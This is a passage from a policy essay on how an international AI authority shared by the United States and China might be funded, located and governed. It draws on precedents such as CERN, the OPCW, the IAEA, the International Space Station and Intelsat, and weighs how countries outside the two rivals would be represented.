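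The authority also needs a way to divide its costs that members do not have to renegotiate every year. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, contributions depend on national income and members review them every three years, according to Völkerrechtsblog. An AI authority could instead charge a yearly fee of $10 on each of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, which would raise about $200 million. But American companies own most of these chips, so the authority would again rely heavily on one country unless it capped each country's total.

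Voluntary gifts are a riskier source of money. The World Health Organization relied on them for most of its budget. After the United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave, the organisation cut its planned spending for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. A donor can also attach conditions to a gift, which would be dangerous for an inspectorate even if the donor never left.

The OPCW's members usually approved its budget by consensus, but in November 2018 they had to vote for the first time because Russia and its allies objected, as The Moscow Times (2018) reported. The dispute followed the decision to set up a team that would name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The budget passed, but if the rules had required consensus, Russia could have blocked the new team's funding. The two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose would give each rival the same power.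 A simple safeguard is to let last year's budget continue until the council agrees on a new one.

### One seat or several?

Rivals that cannot agree on one location may be able to share several. On the International Space Station, each partner keeps legal jurisdiction over the parts it supplied, and the partners have agreed not to bring claims against one another, according to Völkerrechtsblog. The United States and Russia have kept running the station together throughout the war in Ukraine.

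An AI authority could build one test centre in the United States for American models and another in China for Chinese ones, with staff from both countries at each. No model would have to leave its own country, but the host could shut out the other side's staff at any time. Each centre could carry on without the other, whereas the space station's partners need each other every day to keep it working.

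Forethought suggests a stronger safeguard for the computers in its proposed joint AI project. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that could turn off the data centres. The founders would also hold separate parts of the encrypted model. These measures would make it harder for the United States to seize the project. But if any one government could use the switches alone, it might stop the work over an unrelated dispute.

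The IAEA has its headquarters in Vienna and regional inspection offices in Toronto and Tokyo, which shorten inspectors' journeys. An AI authority could likewise spread training and research across several countries while keeping its inspection records in one well-guarded place.

Rotating an institution between host cities is expensive. The European Parliament meets in both Brussels and Strasbourg, and the EU's auditors estimated in 2014 that leaving Strasbourg would save €114 million a year. An inspectorate that moved its archives every few years would also risk theft during each move. Its members could instead rotate the chair and the meeting place, and keep the records in one place.

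The EU agency that runs shared border and visa databases shows how a reserve seat can work. Its head office is in Tallinn and its main computers are in Strasbourg. A backup centre in the Austrian Alps can take over if the Strasbourg site fails. All three sites are in the EU, so the arrangement protects the databases better against fires and power cuts than against a political dispute.

### What would everyone else get?

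A body that the United States and China run as equals may seem fair to them but not to countries such as Kenya or Brazil. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a Brazilian company that wanted to train a mid-sized model would need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector. The technical staff would pass everything they learned about Brazil's data centres to the American and Chinese governments, and Brazil would have no vote. If Brazil stayed out of the agreement, members would deny it AI chips.

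Scher and colleagues give mainly practical reasons for a council where only the two countries that lead in AI have a vote. They argue that no agreement would work without those two countries, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. The council could also admit more members later and invite other countries to its debates. These are good reasons to let the two countries veto decisions, but they are weaker reasons to deny every other country a vote.

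If all states had equal votes, a majority with no frontier AI of its own could write rules for the two countries that have most of it, and those two would probably leave. Trager and colleagues accept that powerful states may join only if they get extra influence. They also warn that states with less advanced AI might use an international body to discover the leading states' secrets. Forethought calls its own short list of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but says it may be the only feasible choice.

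If the 15-seat council needed only a majority in each rival's group to pass a new rule, six members could pass it against the other nine. As a compromise, the council could also require three of the five other countries to agree. This would add a third way to block a decision, but it would let countries outside the two camps stop a deal made at their expense.

Those countries have some power even without votes. The Netherlands and Taiwan are home to companies that neither rival can yet fully replace in making the most advanced chips. Smaller countries can also bargain together, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. According to Forethought, they accepted American dominance in 1964 on condition that the members would negotiate new terms later. The new agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40% and required the American company that managed the network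 to hand over control.

Intelsat also shows that an excluded rival may launch a competing network, as the Soviet Union did with Intersputnik in 1971. Intersputnik stayed small, but China is much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in communications satellites, and it already has its own AI organisation. A project that treated China as a minor investor would probably face a serious competitor.

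The objection that other countries are excluded matters less if the United States and China inspect only each other, because the others would give up nothing and might benefit from a slower race. It becomes serious once the two powers decide what everyone else may build. They could start with equal control for a fixed period and, like Intelsat's founders, promise to renegotiate. But the United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so it had less to lose by making that promise. Two governments that expected AI to make them stronger every year might never choose to share control with other countries, so the treaty should end their special powers on a set date unless the other members vote to renew them.
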